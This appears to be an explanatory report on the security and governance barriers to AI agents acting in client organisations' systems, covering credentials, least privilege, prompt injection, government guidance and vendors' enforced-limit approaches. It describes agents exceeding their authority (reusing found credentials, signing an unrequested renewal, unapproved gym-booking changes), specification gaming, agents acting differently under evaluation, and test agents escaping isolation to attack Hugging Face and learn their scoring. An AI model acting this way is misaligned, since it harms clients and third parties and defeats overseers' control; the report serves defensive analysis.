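# Security and governance barriers to AI agents that work inside other organisations' systems

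## What it means for an agent to act in another organisation's systems

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools such as databases, email or command lines. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent sends emails, edits records or restarts servers itself.

Companies increasingly want agents to do this in systems that belong to someone else. A *service provider* (an outside company such as a managed IT firm, a consultancy or a software supplier) might send an agent into a *client environment* (the systems, accounts and data of the organisation the work is for). The two companies then have to agree on what the agent may do, although neither can specify in advance the exact steps it will take. Most of the security and governance barriers come from that difficulty.

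### How an agent reaches an outside system

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and guidelines, defined an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The model by itself touches nothing. It produces text, and the scaffolding turns some of that text into action. One step of a job on a database runs roughly like this:

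1. The scaffolding gives the model the goal, a list of available tools and whatever the agent has read so far.
2. The model answers with a request, for instance to run a particular query.
3. The scaffolding sends the query to the database server along with a *credential*, a secret such as a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is asking.
4. The server checks the credential and either runs the query or refuses it.
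5. The result joins the material that the model reads, and the model picks its next request.

The server in step 4 receives a credential and a query, but no information about the goal or why the model chose that query. Many kinds of credential also don't show that the request comes from an agent.

An *access token* is a credential, issued by a server, that specifies what its holder may do and usually when it expires. The *scope* of a permission is the set of resources and operations it covers. An administrator can make a token very narrow, for example by allowing its holder only to read two particular tables for the next hour.

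In practice, companies often control agents' access more loosely. NIST's *Back to the Future*, written by two of the institute's identity engineers, describes the shortcuts they take. People share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to establish afterwards who did what. Developers give agents long-lived keys, which anyone who finds them in a configuration file can use. Others run the agent under a local user account, which lets it do everything the user may do. The paper draws on public comments and conversations with companies, which show that these habits are common but don't measure how widespread they are.

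An agent usually reaches an outside system through a connector, which translates the agent's requests into calls that the system understands. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) spares developers from writing a new connector for every pairing of agent and system. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a protocol that gives agents a consistent way to discover and use outside tools, data sources and services. For permission, MCP relies on OAuth, an older standard that lets a program into an account with a token, so nobody has to share the password. A tool's presence on an MCP list shows that the agent can call it, but not that the agent is permitted to, as Zhou and Zhang point out in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026).

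### How an agent differs from ordinary software and from an employee

Ordinary software has logged into other companies' systems for decades. A nightly backup script may have a password and very broad access, and clients tolerate this because its steps are fixed in code that someone can read beforehand. Agents don't offer that assurance because, as Zhou and Zhang explain, an agent works out its control flow (the order in which a program does things) while it runs, using text that mixes instructions with outside observations. Two routes to the same goal may touch different data and have different effects, and permission for one need not cover the other. An agent can therefore finish its task but exceed its authority along the way. In its comments to NIST, the think tank CNAS (2026) concluded that organisations now have to trust a system's judgment as well as its execution.

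An agent resembles a visiting technician in that both exercise judgment, receive a goal and need access. But the technician logs in under a name, can explain the decision afterwards and has a job to lose. NIST's engineers warn that agents try many routes faster than any person could, and that with broad access they may use unexpected tools or data and end up deleting whole datasets. Most technicians know not to use a colleague's password if they find one, but the engineers add that an agent, even under strict limits, may come across a forgotten credential and use it to gain further access.

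### How agents cross a company boundary

Three arrangements are common, and ownership differs between them.

| Arrangement | Who owns the agent | Who controls the credentials | Who owns the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A service provider's agent works in a client environment | The provider | The client grants them; the provider usually holds them | The client |
| One company's agent calls another company's service or agent | The calling company, and the other company too if an agent answers | The company that receives the call issues them to the caller | Each company owns its own, but some of it crosses with every call |
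| A supplier's product has standing access to many customers' data | The supplier | Each customer grants its own; the supplier holds all of them | The customers |

A client can shut a provider's agent out of its systems by *revocation*, which means withdrawing access it has granted. The client has much less insight into the agent itself, because the provider normally holds the model, the instructions and the agent's records.

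An agent that calls another company's service keeps running on its own company's systems and sends only requests across the boundary. For example, a purchasing agent might ask a supplier's system for a price. The other company may also use an agent to respond, and a second protocol, Agent-to-Agent (A2A), covers those exchanges. In *Your agents are leaving the building* (Grannis, 2026), members of Google Cloud's technology office describe such collaboration between companies as already established. Google sells agents, so they may be overstating how common it is. One of them, John Abel, says it is still an open question how much one company may let its agent do for another and which contract terms should govern the work.

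An agent built into a supplier's product is the easiest arrangement to overlook, because the customer only connects the product, say a sales assistant, to its customer records and approves the connection once. In a shared online service, each customer has its own *tenant*, a separate area within the service. The supplier may hold access tokens for hundreds of tenants in one place, so a single theft or mistake can affect them all.

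Real jobs often combine these arrangements. For example, a provider's agent working in a client's database may pass what it reads to a third company's hosted service. In Zhou and Zhang's analysis, each boundary between organisations needs its own decision, because the right to read a document does not include the right to send it on.

### An invented example

Suppose a service provider maintains databases for 40 clients. One client has a live database of orders and a test copy. Every night, a job refills the test copy with sample data and runs checks on it. Last night the job failed. The client asks for a repair, and the provider gives the task to its agent.

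The agent reads the job's log and finds that the job could not write to one table. It could fix this by changing the permission on that table, running the job under an account with more rights, or deleting the test copy and rebuilding it. A human technician might do any of these. Rebuilding is quick and harmless if the address in the job's settings points to the test copy, but if someone has mistyped the address, the agent deletes the client's orders. This can happen without an attacker, and researchers at Princeton University argued in their comments to NIST that unreliable behaviour is itself a security vulnerability.

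Four terms from computer security recur in discussions of such cases:

- *Least privilege* is the rule that an actor gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task lasts. Here the agent would have rights to the one test copy until the job runs again.
- A *confused deputy* is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its own authority for a person who lacks that authority. An employee of one client might get the provider's agent to fetch another client's data.
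- *Prompt injection* is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A customer could type such text into the comment field of an order, and it might reach the agent through a log.
- *Blast radius* is the harm an agent could still do after all enforced controls have had their effect. If one credential opens every database that the provider maintains, a small test repair has a blast radius of 40 companies.

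### What both companies have to settle first

Before the client lets the agent in, the two companies need answers to at least these questions:

- Identity: will the client's systems recognise the agent as an agent, or will they record its actions under the name of the provider or of a technician?
- Scope: which database may the agent touch, with which operations and for how long, and what keeps it out of the other 39 clients?
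- Destructive actions: what stops the agent from deleting live data, and can the client undo a deletion?
- Approval: which steps must wait for a person, at which company, and will that person know enough to refuse?
- Responsibility: if the orders disappear, who restores them, and who pays under the contract?

Answering one of these questions does little without answering the others. For example, reliable identification lets a client establish which agent deleted its orders, but it does not prevent the deletion if the agent's permissions are too broad.

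Official work on identity is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues published their paper as a list of questions to industry, including how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They planned to start with agents inside enterprises, where a company has more control over both the agent and the systems it uses, and to address external agents from untrusted sources later. An agent from a known provider fits this plan poorly, because its source is not untrusted but the client does not control it.

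### Whether these questions hold up adoption

In January 2026, NIST asked the public to what extent security threats were creating barriers to wider use of agents. It published a summary of the responses in May as AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The analysis reports wide agreement among commenters that agents present novel threats, that security concerns are a barrier to adoption, and that the established principles of computer security remain relevant but need adapting.

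*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts over 80 substantive comments. The commenters it lists are mostly AI developers, cloud and identity companies, security vendors and trade associations, with some academics and think tanks. Many of these organisations sell agents or products for securing them. NIST had also stated in its announcement that the security challenges "hinder adoption today", which invited commenters to agree. Their agreement is good evidence of what worries the industry, but much weaker evidence of how many projects those worries have stopped.

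The commenters' requests are more informative, because they match the questions that a provider and a client face. Okta and others want agents to have their own identities. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others want at least one layer of enforcement outside the model, because they do not trust the model to refuse a malicious instruction. Docusign and ServiceNow favour human checks on *consequential actions*, those that are hard to reverse, costly, regulated or visible outside the organisation. Anthropic and Microsoft observed that current US definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that had permission to act and caused harm anyway.

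The share of respondents who see security as an obstacle varies considerably between surveys. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports the highest figure, with nearly two-thirds of respondents naming security and risk concerns as the top barrier to fully scaling agents. McKinsey surveyed people at about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. It chose respondents with responsibility for or expertise in AI governance, risk management or investment, who were probably more likely than others to name risk. KPMG (2026) surveyed business leaders in several regions and found that 42% named data privacy and cybersecurity as a barrier to scaling AI, while 34% named data quality. In a *Harvard Business Review* survey reported by Fortune (2025), 31% named cybersecurity and privacy as a main challenge, and 23% named the quality of outputs.

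Other surveys rank different obstacles first. Among the leaders Deloitte surveyed about agents, 72% lacked unified, accessible data and 70% did not feel that they could trust and govern agents. SecureWorld's *Agentic AI Adoption Gap Is a Security and Change Management Problem* reports that a different McKinsey survey found that change management and departments working in isolation held agents back. Security is clearly among the leading obstacles, but whether it is the main one depends on who answers and which options the questionnaire offers. Consultancies that sell advice on AI ran most of these surveys, so they have a conflict of interest, though a milder one than a security vendor's.

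Companies are deploying agents in the meantime. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. At organisations with revenues of a billion dollars or more, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%, and no more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in any one function. KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026), which covers companies in 20 countries, gives higher figures, with 32% deploying and scaling agents and a further 27% coordinating several of them across the business. Governance lags behind deployment, as only 21% of the 3,235 business and IT leaders in a Deloitte survey said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents.

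The concern seems to affect what companies let agents do more than whether they use them at all. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 43% of the businesses in KPMG's survey had barred agents from acting on their own in certain high-risk uses. The news site VentureBeat asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let automated checks approve certain changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% said yes in August, down from 75% in July. A different mix of respondents may explain part of such a large drop in one month.

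Amazon's cloud division, AWS, interviewed 154 executives and found that some companies still apply reviews designed for six-month projects to work that takes days. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* that some teams respond to this caution by no longer asking for permission. AWS sells agents and gains from faster approval, but teams have also used earlier kinds of software without approval.

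All these figures concern agents in general. When an agent works in a client's systems, the client must also consent, and it risks losing its data while the provider saves the labour. The obstacle is probably larger in these cases, though this is an inference from the incentives, not a survey result.

There are three competing views on how to proceed. The first is to limit agents to low-risk tasks until the controls have been shown to work. The provider's agent would read the log and suggest a repair, and a technician would carry it out. The second is to let the agent rebuild the test copy now, within enforced limits, using a credential that cannot open the live database whatever the model outputs. The third is to start with shared standards for identity and *delegation*, which means passing part of one's authority to another person, program or agent under stated conditions. Under this approach,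 the client's server should be able to verify which agent is calling, on whose behalf and with what authority before companies let agents into each other's systems on any scale.

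## The case for keeping agents to low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, sets out the cautious view most fully. The directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, it is the first security guidance specifically on agents that several governments have coordinated.

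The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping or reducing a low-value process may be safer. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

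The agencies ask each organisation to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, rather than listing which tasks count as low-risk. In the failed database job example, reading the log would probably rank low, unless it contains customers' details. Rebuilding the test copy would rank higher because of the risk to the live orders.

It is also unclear how strict the rule is meant to be. In its summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations should limit agents to low-risk tasks. In its announcement, CISA (2026) warned against broad access but left out that restriction. The guidance also includes controls for high-stakes actions, such as human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. An organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little use for those controls, so the agencies seem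 to offer the rule as a default and to expect that some organisations will use agents for riskier tasks.

### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the dangers into five groups and illustrate each with an invented scenario. The first group, privilege risks, concerns what an agent may reach. Some of their examples are mundane, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The main scenario is about an agent that handles purchasing:

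1. A company wants its agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers without delays, so it grants broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, when it first deploys the agent.
2. Over time, other agents in the company come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions without checking them.
3. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses in its work. Nobody had considered the tool a serious risk, but through it the attacker gains the use of all the agent's permissions.
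4. The attacker sends carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments that an ordinary user could not. The agent is now a confused deputy.
5. The systems record each action under the agent's trusted identity. The logs look legitimate, no alert goes off, and the company takes longer to notice.

The tool in step 3 deserved its low risk rating on its own, but it became dangerous because the agent using it could approve payments. A client that admits a provider's agent has the same problem, and may not know which tools the agent uses.

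Design and configuration risks come from how a company sets up the agent and the systems around it. In the agencies' scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier, gives it broad access at start-up and never checks that access again. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on stored approvals and can use account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. Nothing separates this agent from those that handle billing and refunds, so the attacker reaches them too.

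An agent can also cause harm with permissions that suit its job. The agencies describe one that installs security patches and can therefore write to any part of the company's file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not in the group allowed to give such orders. The agencies class this as a behaviour risk, along with cases where nobody intends harm. For example, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running as long as possible might switch off security updates because they require a restart. This is *specification gaming*, in which an agent meets the literal goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

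Structural risks arise when many agents and tools depend on one another. In the agencies' scenario for these risks, a small flaw in coordination makes agents pass unclear subtasks back and forth until they strain the system. Some agents begin to produce false output, which others accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions to the rest. The agencies add that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which gives an attacker an easy way to get a tool selected.

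The last group of risks concerns accountability. When several agents contribute to a decision to approve a payment, the company may be unable to tell which one caused a mistake, because the records are scattered and very long, and running the same request again may produce different actions. If some of the agents belong to a provider and others to its client, each company will also hold only part of the record.

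All five scenarios are hypothetical, so they show how failures could occur but not how often. Most also depend on access that was too broad or that nobody rechecked. A supporter of enforced limits could therefore accept all five and conclude that companies should fix the permissions and then let agents do riskier work, so the cautious view needs a further argument for waiting.

### The argument for waiting

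The case for keeping agents to low-risk tasks starts with the difficulty of certifying their behaviour in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that the results of current security evaluations may change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently when they are under evaluation. Even if an agent has passed every test, a client therefore learns little from those results about what it will do with an unfamiliar database.

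The difficulty of predicting what an agent will do also makes it harder to set enforced limits correctly. If a company could predict which steps an agent would try, it could block the harmful ones and permit the rest. Without that knowledge, it may leave open a route that nobody considered. Restricting the agent to low-risk work reduces the damage from such an oversight.

The agencies also consider the relevant standards immature. They say two widely used threat catalogues, OWASP's 2025 list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, focus on weaknesses in models and may miss attacks specific to agents. Their reading list does include a newer OWASP list for agents. Official advice has continued to change since May. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes practical advice that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 20 August for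 use until formal guidance is ready. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten practices for preparing for and dealing with incidents involving rogue agents. These practices are voluntary, so a client cannot assume that its provider follows them.

The case for caution looks stronger when a provider's agent runs in a client's environment, because the client suffers the harm but neither chose nor configured the agent. This is an inference from the six agencies' argument, since they wrote for organisations that develop, supply or run agents and do not discuss this situation. A company that runs its own agent can choose the model and change the instructions. If a provider's agent deletes a client's orders, a contract may entitle the client to compensation, but data with no backup cannot be recovered.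 Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, makes a related complaint that the October practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

The agencies' incentives probably incline them towards caution. They do not sell agents, unlike many of the companies that commented to NIST, but their job is to prevent security failures, and they lose nothing when a repair takes a technician all night. Forrester notes that the agencies aimed the guidance at high-impact systems in government and critical infrastructure, although it expects other organisations to adopt the guidance too. Rules that suit a power grid may be too strict for a lower-risk system such as a retailer's test database.

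### Two incidents in mid-2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them.

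In a notice responding to the incident on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity, so the test did not reflect ordinary use. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a provider's repair agent would break into other systems. It is better evidence about containment, because a leading AI developer meant to keep its agents inside a test environment and failed, and its failure harmed another company. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. The directorate still encouraged organisations to adopt agents, but advised them to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to expand autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature.

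The second incident was much smaller but closer to everyday use. On 10 August, ABC News reported that an Australian man's AI assistant had made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. In a notice the next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated the case as an example of specification gaming. It told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review their actions, particularly where other companies' services or other users may be involved. The directorate relied on the news report and did not describe an investigation of its own.

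The gym case partly supports the cautious view, because the harm fell on a customer and a business that had not chosen to use the agent. But most people would call booking a gym class low-risk, and Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* observes that marketing for agents nearly always uses bookings as the prime example. The user could therefore have followed the directorate's advice about which tasks to choose and still caused the harm. What an agent can do depends on the systems it can reach and the flaws in them, so a company that rates only the assigned task will underestimate the risk.

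### What the rule would cost

The main objection is that the rule excludes most of the work clients would want an agent to do. Client environments are full of sensitive data, and repairs usually require changes to something the business depends on. Under a strict reading, the provider's agent could explain why the nightly job failed if the log contained nothing confidential, but a technician would have to do the rest. No survey measures how much client work this would rule out. However, VentureBeat's survey on automated approval of changes to live systems found that many companies already go beyond the rule in their own systems or plan to.

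Critics also warn that strict rules drive staff to tools that nobody supervises. In a survey of 2,000 UK and US employees by the security company BlackFog, 86% used AI for work at least weekly, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). TechIntelPro, describing what appears to be the same survey, adds that many turned to unapproved tools when the official ones were unavailable or inadequate, and that 51% connected such tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. Agents often go unnoticed too. According to TechInformed, a Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they had not known about, and 65% reported incidents involving agents in the previous 12 months. Token Security, which commissioned that survey, and BlackFog both benefit from concern about unsupervised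 AI.

These figures show that unsupervised use is common, but not that strict rules cause it. An article in TechRadar offers more direct evidence, reporting that unauthorised use fell by 89% at a healthcare system that replaced its ban on AI with approved tools. However, that is a single organisation, and the six agencies do not propose a ban. An approved agent that reads logs and suggests repairs might meet much of the demand for unauthorised tools. The danger is harder to manage across a company boundary, because a provider's technician who pastes a client's records into an unapproved agent exposes the client, which cannot see it happen.

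### Expanding autonomy in stages

In response to the objection, the agencies recommend loosening the restriction through phased deployment, in which an organisation gradually gives an agent more access and independence, keeps evaluating it and withdraws both after failures. The UK's NCSC, in a blog post that New Business republished, likewise recommends starting with tightly bounded pilots. It says an agent is "not ready for deployment" if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

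The database provider might expand the agent's role in stages. At first the agent would read the log and propose a repair. Later it would prepare the commands for a technician to check and run, though this check helps only if the technician catches mistakes. After that, the agent would rebuild test copies by itself, using a credential that expires when the job ends. It would repair live databases last, if at all.

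The agencies do not specify what record of success an agent needs to move from one stage to the next. They want continuous evaluation to decide this, but they also consider today's evaluations unreliable. A clean working record is limited evidence of safety, because an agent that makes a disastrous mistake in one job out of 100, independently each time, still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 jobs without making one. A long clean record on test copies also may not predict how the agent will behave on live databases or when someone is trying to manipulate it.

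Reversibility is a firmer basis for expanding what agents may do, because a client can test it without predicting the agent's behaviour. The client can delete a test copy, restore it from a backup and time how long that takes. If the restoration works and the agent's credential opens nothing else, the client loses perhaps an hour to a mistaken rebuild. The client's preparation has then made the task low-risk, so the cautious rule would permit it. However, restoring a backup cannot undo every kind of harm, such as an agent sending customer records to another company.

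## The case for deploying agents inside enforced limits

Supporters of enforced limits would let agents handle payments, customer records and live systems now, provided that controls outside the AI model keep possible harm within bounds the company has accepted. By the same reasoning, a client that has practised restoring its test copy can let an agent rebuild it without trusting the agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are the main companies making this case. All three sell agents, so they lose revenue when customers delay adopting them.

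### OpenAI's three measures of risk

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs that came out in August, starts from the difference between access and permission. A valid credential gets an agent into a system, but the company may not want the agent to do everything that the credential makes possible. OpenAI illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices:

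1. A company gives the agent the job of processing invoices, with access to the payment system.
2. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would interrupt the processing.
3. It infers that a renewal would help with its task, and tries to pay for one.
4. The supplier is on the permitted list and the amount is below the limit, so the payment system has no reason to refuse.

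The renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent authority to sign one. An employee would probably recognise a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop, because its rules don't cover renewals. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for anything beyond it. For example, the payment system could pay only invoices that match an existing purchase order and send everything else to a person. Routine invoices would still go through without delay.

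This example is harder to dismiss than most of the six agencies' scenarios, which depend on overly broad access. It involves no attacker, and an agent that pays invoices does need access to the payment system.

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing deployments:

- The *reachable surface* is all the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
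- The *effective blast radius* is the blast radius as defined earlier.
- The *maximum completed effect* is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

The purchase-order check reduces the invoice agent's maximum completed effect from making a new contract to paying an invoice that matches an order. The agent can still read the same documents and contact the same payment system, so its reachable surface stays the same, and a count of its permissions would not show the improvement.

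Human approval is less effective at protecting information. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each reply before it is sent. By then the agent has already read the sensitive records, and it might disclose them by another permitted route. A company therefore has to limit what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

None of the measures requires anyone to estimate how likely the agent is to misbehave. This is an advantage if the six agencies are right that today's evaluations are unreliable. But the measures don't establish how much possible harm is acceptable, and an assessor can include only the outcomes they think of.

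### Anthropic's case against aiming for zero risk

Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, warns in *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026) that refusing agents drives staff to unsupervised ones. The security team then has no records of what those agents do and usually can't switch them off. He also warns that approving agents without controls leads to incidents that set back the company's plans. He wants security teams to make the risk visible and limit it, so that someone with the authority to accept it can do so deliberately. In his view, a company that waits for zero risk will wait forever, because the web is full of attackers and the models keep changing.

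The six agencies don't demand zero risk either, and Clinton advises companies to gain experience with low-risk agents. He and the agencies disagree more about how fast to deploy agents and how far enforced limits can make a sensitive task acceptable today.

Anthropic's security team asks four questions about each proposed use:

- What material does the agent read that an attacker could have written or altered?
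- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
- How far would the harm spread, and how severe would it be, if the agent acted against the company's intentions?
- Can the security team see what the agent does and tell its actions from a person's?

The team then applies a version of least privilege. It starts with a small group of users, watches the records and then expands access.

Clinton distinguishes two kinds of identity that an agent can act under. A *service account* belongs to no person and exists for one purpose, such as sorting support tickets. With a *human credential*, the agent acts under an employee's login and the employee is responsible for the result. Clinton warns that incidents become impossible to explain in the ambiguous area between the two, where an agent uses someone's delegated identity in systems that the person isn't watching.

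A provider's agent could easily end up in that area. For example, a technician might start the database repair under a personal login and go home while the agent works overnight. The client's records would then name a technician who saw none of the agent's actions and whom the client may never have met. A service account that the client creates for this one job would be clearer.

Clinton's best evidence is an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to incidents. It could read production logs, post messages in the company's chat system and draft a report, but could not edit or delete anything. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel.

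In November 2025, Anthropic moved the agent from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause before any person had arrived. It then used the chat system to ask a second agent, which could write code, for a fix. The second agent prepared one, and a person reviewed it before it reached the live system.

Clinton concludes that controls can contain even unpredictable agents, and the review did stop the change from going live unchecked. But Anthropic had underestimated what its agent could do. The agent's permission to post messages also let it request code changes, because another agent was reading the channel. A provider's agent with access to a client's chat system might reach the client's own agents in the same way, and the provider may not know what those agents can do.

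The team had also treated its own logs as trusted. Many companies' logs contain text typed by outsiders, such as the order comment in the earlier example, so a provider should be more cautious about trusting a client's logs than the team was about trusting its own.

### Microsoft's comparison with insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, makes a similar case in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), an essay he posted on X on 10 October. He writes that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to particular lines of code, but nobody can trace a model's output to its training data or internal settings in that way. Companies nevertheless give models sensitive data and let them take critical actions. He adds that a supplier's assurances do not relieve those companies of responsibility.

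Nadella recommends treating advanced models as insider risks, a term security staff use for people whose legitimate access would let them do harm. Such a person may be malicious, make a mistake or lose control of an account to an attacker. Companies already establish powerful employees' identities, limit their privileges and log their activity. For AI, he wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", which means the controls on what a model can reach and do must be outside the model.

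He proposes seven principles, including that no model should be the only check on its own work, that every meaningful action should leave a record nobody can alter, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. He accepts that models can test one another, but warns that a company may end up with one opaque model monitoring another. In November he repeated the argument at a bank's event in Sydney, calling for every agent and model to have its own identity, permissions and audit trail (Neely, *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, 2026).

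The Business Index's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Tells Businesses to Treat AI as an Insider Threat* (2026) criticises a leading seller of workplace AI for leaving the cost and liability of these controls with buyers. The criticism is fair, but buyers would need their own controls even if suppliers paid for them, because a supplier can't enforce permissions inside every customer's systems.

The comparison with insiders also shows that enforced limits cannot prevent all harm. According to *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can offer AI, conventional cyber security is needed to defend AI against outside attacks but cannot solve the problem of AI insiders. An insider does harm with access the organisation granted on purpose. Narrower access reduces the harm, but an agent that must change live data to do its job can always change it wrongly. The paper also objects that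 technology companies fund or conduct much of the research on AI safety, and compares this to tobacco companies' sponsorship of research on smoking.

Microsoft is also trying to improve the behaviour of the models themselves. On 14 September it opened a six-week consultation on Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes the code's main rules. A model must never resist interruption or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors. It must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. If a provider's agent could repair the database only by getting round such a rule, it should report failure. Hennis points out that service desk staff need to know this, because an unfinished job may mean that the model is working as intended.

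The draft currently offers clients little protection. It covers only Microsoft's own MAI family of models, not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Woollacott reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) that Microsoft is not yet using the draft in training and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft describes the draft as a goal rather than a guarantee of current performance.

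Its order of priority is also an awkward fit for a client's environment. The code comes first, then the operator's policies, then users' preferences. Microsoft defines an operator as whoever builds a product on the model or uses it through Microsoft's API. In the database example, the operator is the provider, so the client's rules would probably count as policy only if the provider adopted them. Text in files and tool outputs has no authority by default, which is sensible protection against prompt injection. It also means that a note in the client's database asking people not to delete a table before Friday would have no authority, though a well-behaved model should still take it into account.

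### How far instructions can restrain an agent

The case for enforced limits depends on the claim that instructions alone are a weak defence. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug. A file in the repository contains text telling the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent might comply despite its instructions, but the change won't reach production if the repository's rules block such changes and let the agent propose code but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful.

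Clinton agrees that resistance to prompt injection is improving but incomplete. He also warns against relying on elaborate prompts as controls, because companies will drop them as models become more capable and then have nothing in their place. These admissions are fairly credible, since OpenAI and Anthropic are describing a weakness in their own products. But they also partly serve the two developers' interests, because they shift more of the work of preventing harm to customers.

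Instructions are even weaker protection when the agent belongs to another company. A provider may tell its agent never to touch live data, but the client normally can't read that instruction or find out when someone changes it.

Yet some limits are hard to write as rules that a system can check. Suppose the invoice agent belongs to an outside accounting firm. The firm knows what task it gave the agent, but the client, which runs the payment system, sees only a supplier, an amount and a valid credential. The purchase-order rule solves this problem for invoices because the client's own system can check it. It is much harder to write such a rule for an agent asked to find out why a nightly job fails and fix it.

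### Who controls the strongest limits

OpenAI advises companies to put each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For instance, a payment system should enforce spending thresholds. If the database server blocks a credential from deleting a table, the block works whether the agent was mistaken or manipulated. Nadella traces the idea to a principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanisms that enforce its permissions.

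When a provider's agent works in a client's database, the controls that OpenAI describes would usually fall to the two companies as follows:

| Control | What it can do | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Guide its plans and prompt it to ask for help | Provider |
| Check between the agent and its tools | Compare a proposed action with the task | Provider |
| Isolation and network limits around the agent | Restrict what it can reach and where it can send data | Provider |
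| Permissions on the database | Refuse an operation | Client |
| Monitoring and response | Detect harm and intervene | Each company, for its own systems |

The provider therefore depends on the client for the control that best protects the orders. If a hurried client hands over an administrator's account, the provider can decline it or add its own checks, but it can't make the database block a deletion. So even a provider with good controls could cause a disaster at a client with poor ones.

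Once an agent has read a client's data, the client depends on the provider to keep that data from leaking. Clinton considers a list of permitted destinations the strongest control against prompt injection, because an attacker who takes over the agent still has to get the data out. The provider maintains that list. If one agent environment serves all 40 clients, the list must include every client's systems, and one client's data could reach another's systems. Running a separate environment for each client would prevent this, but a client may be unable to check that the provider does so.

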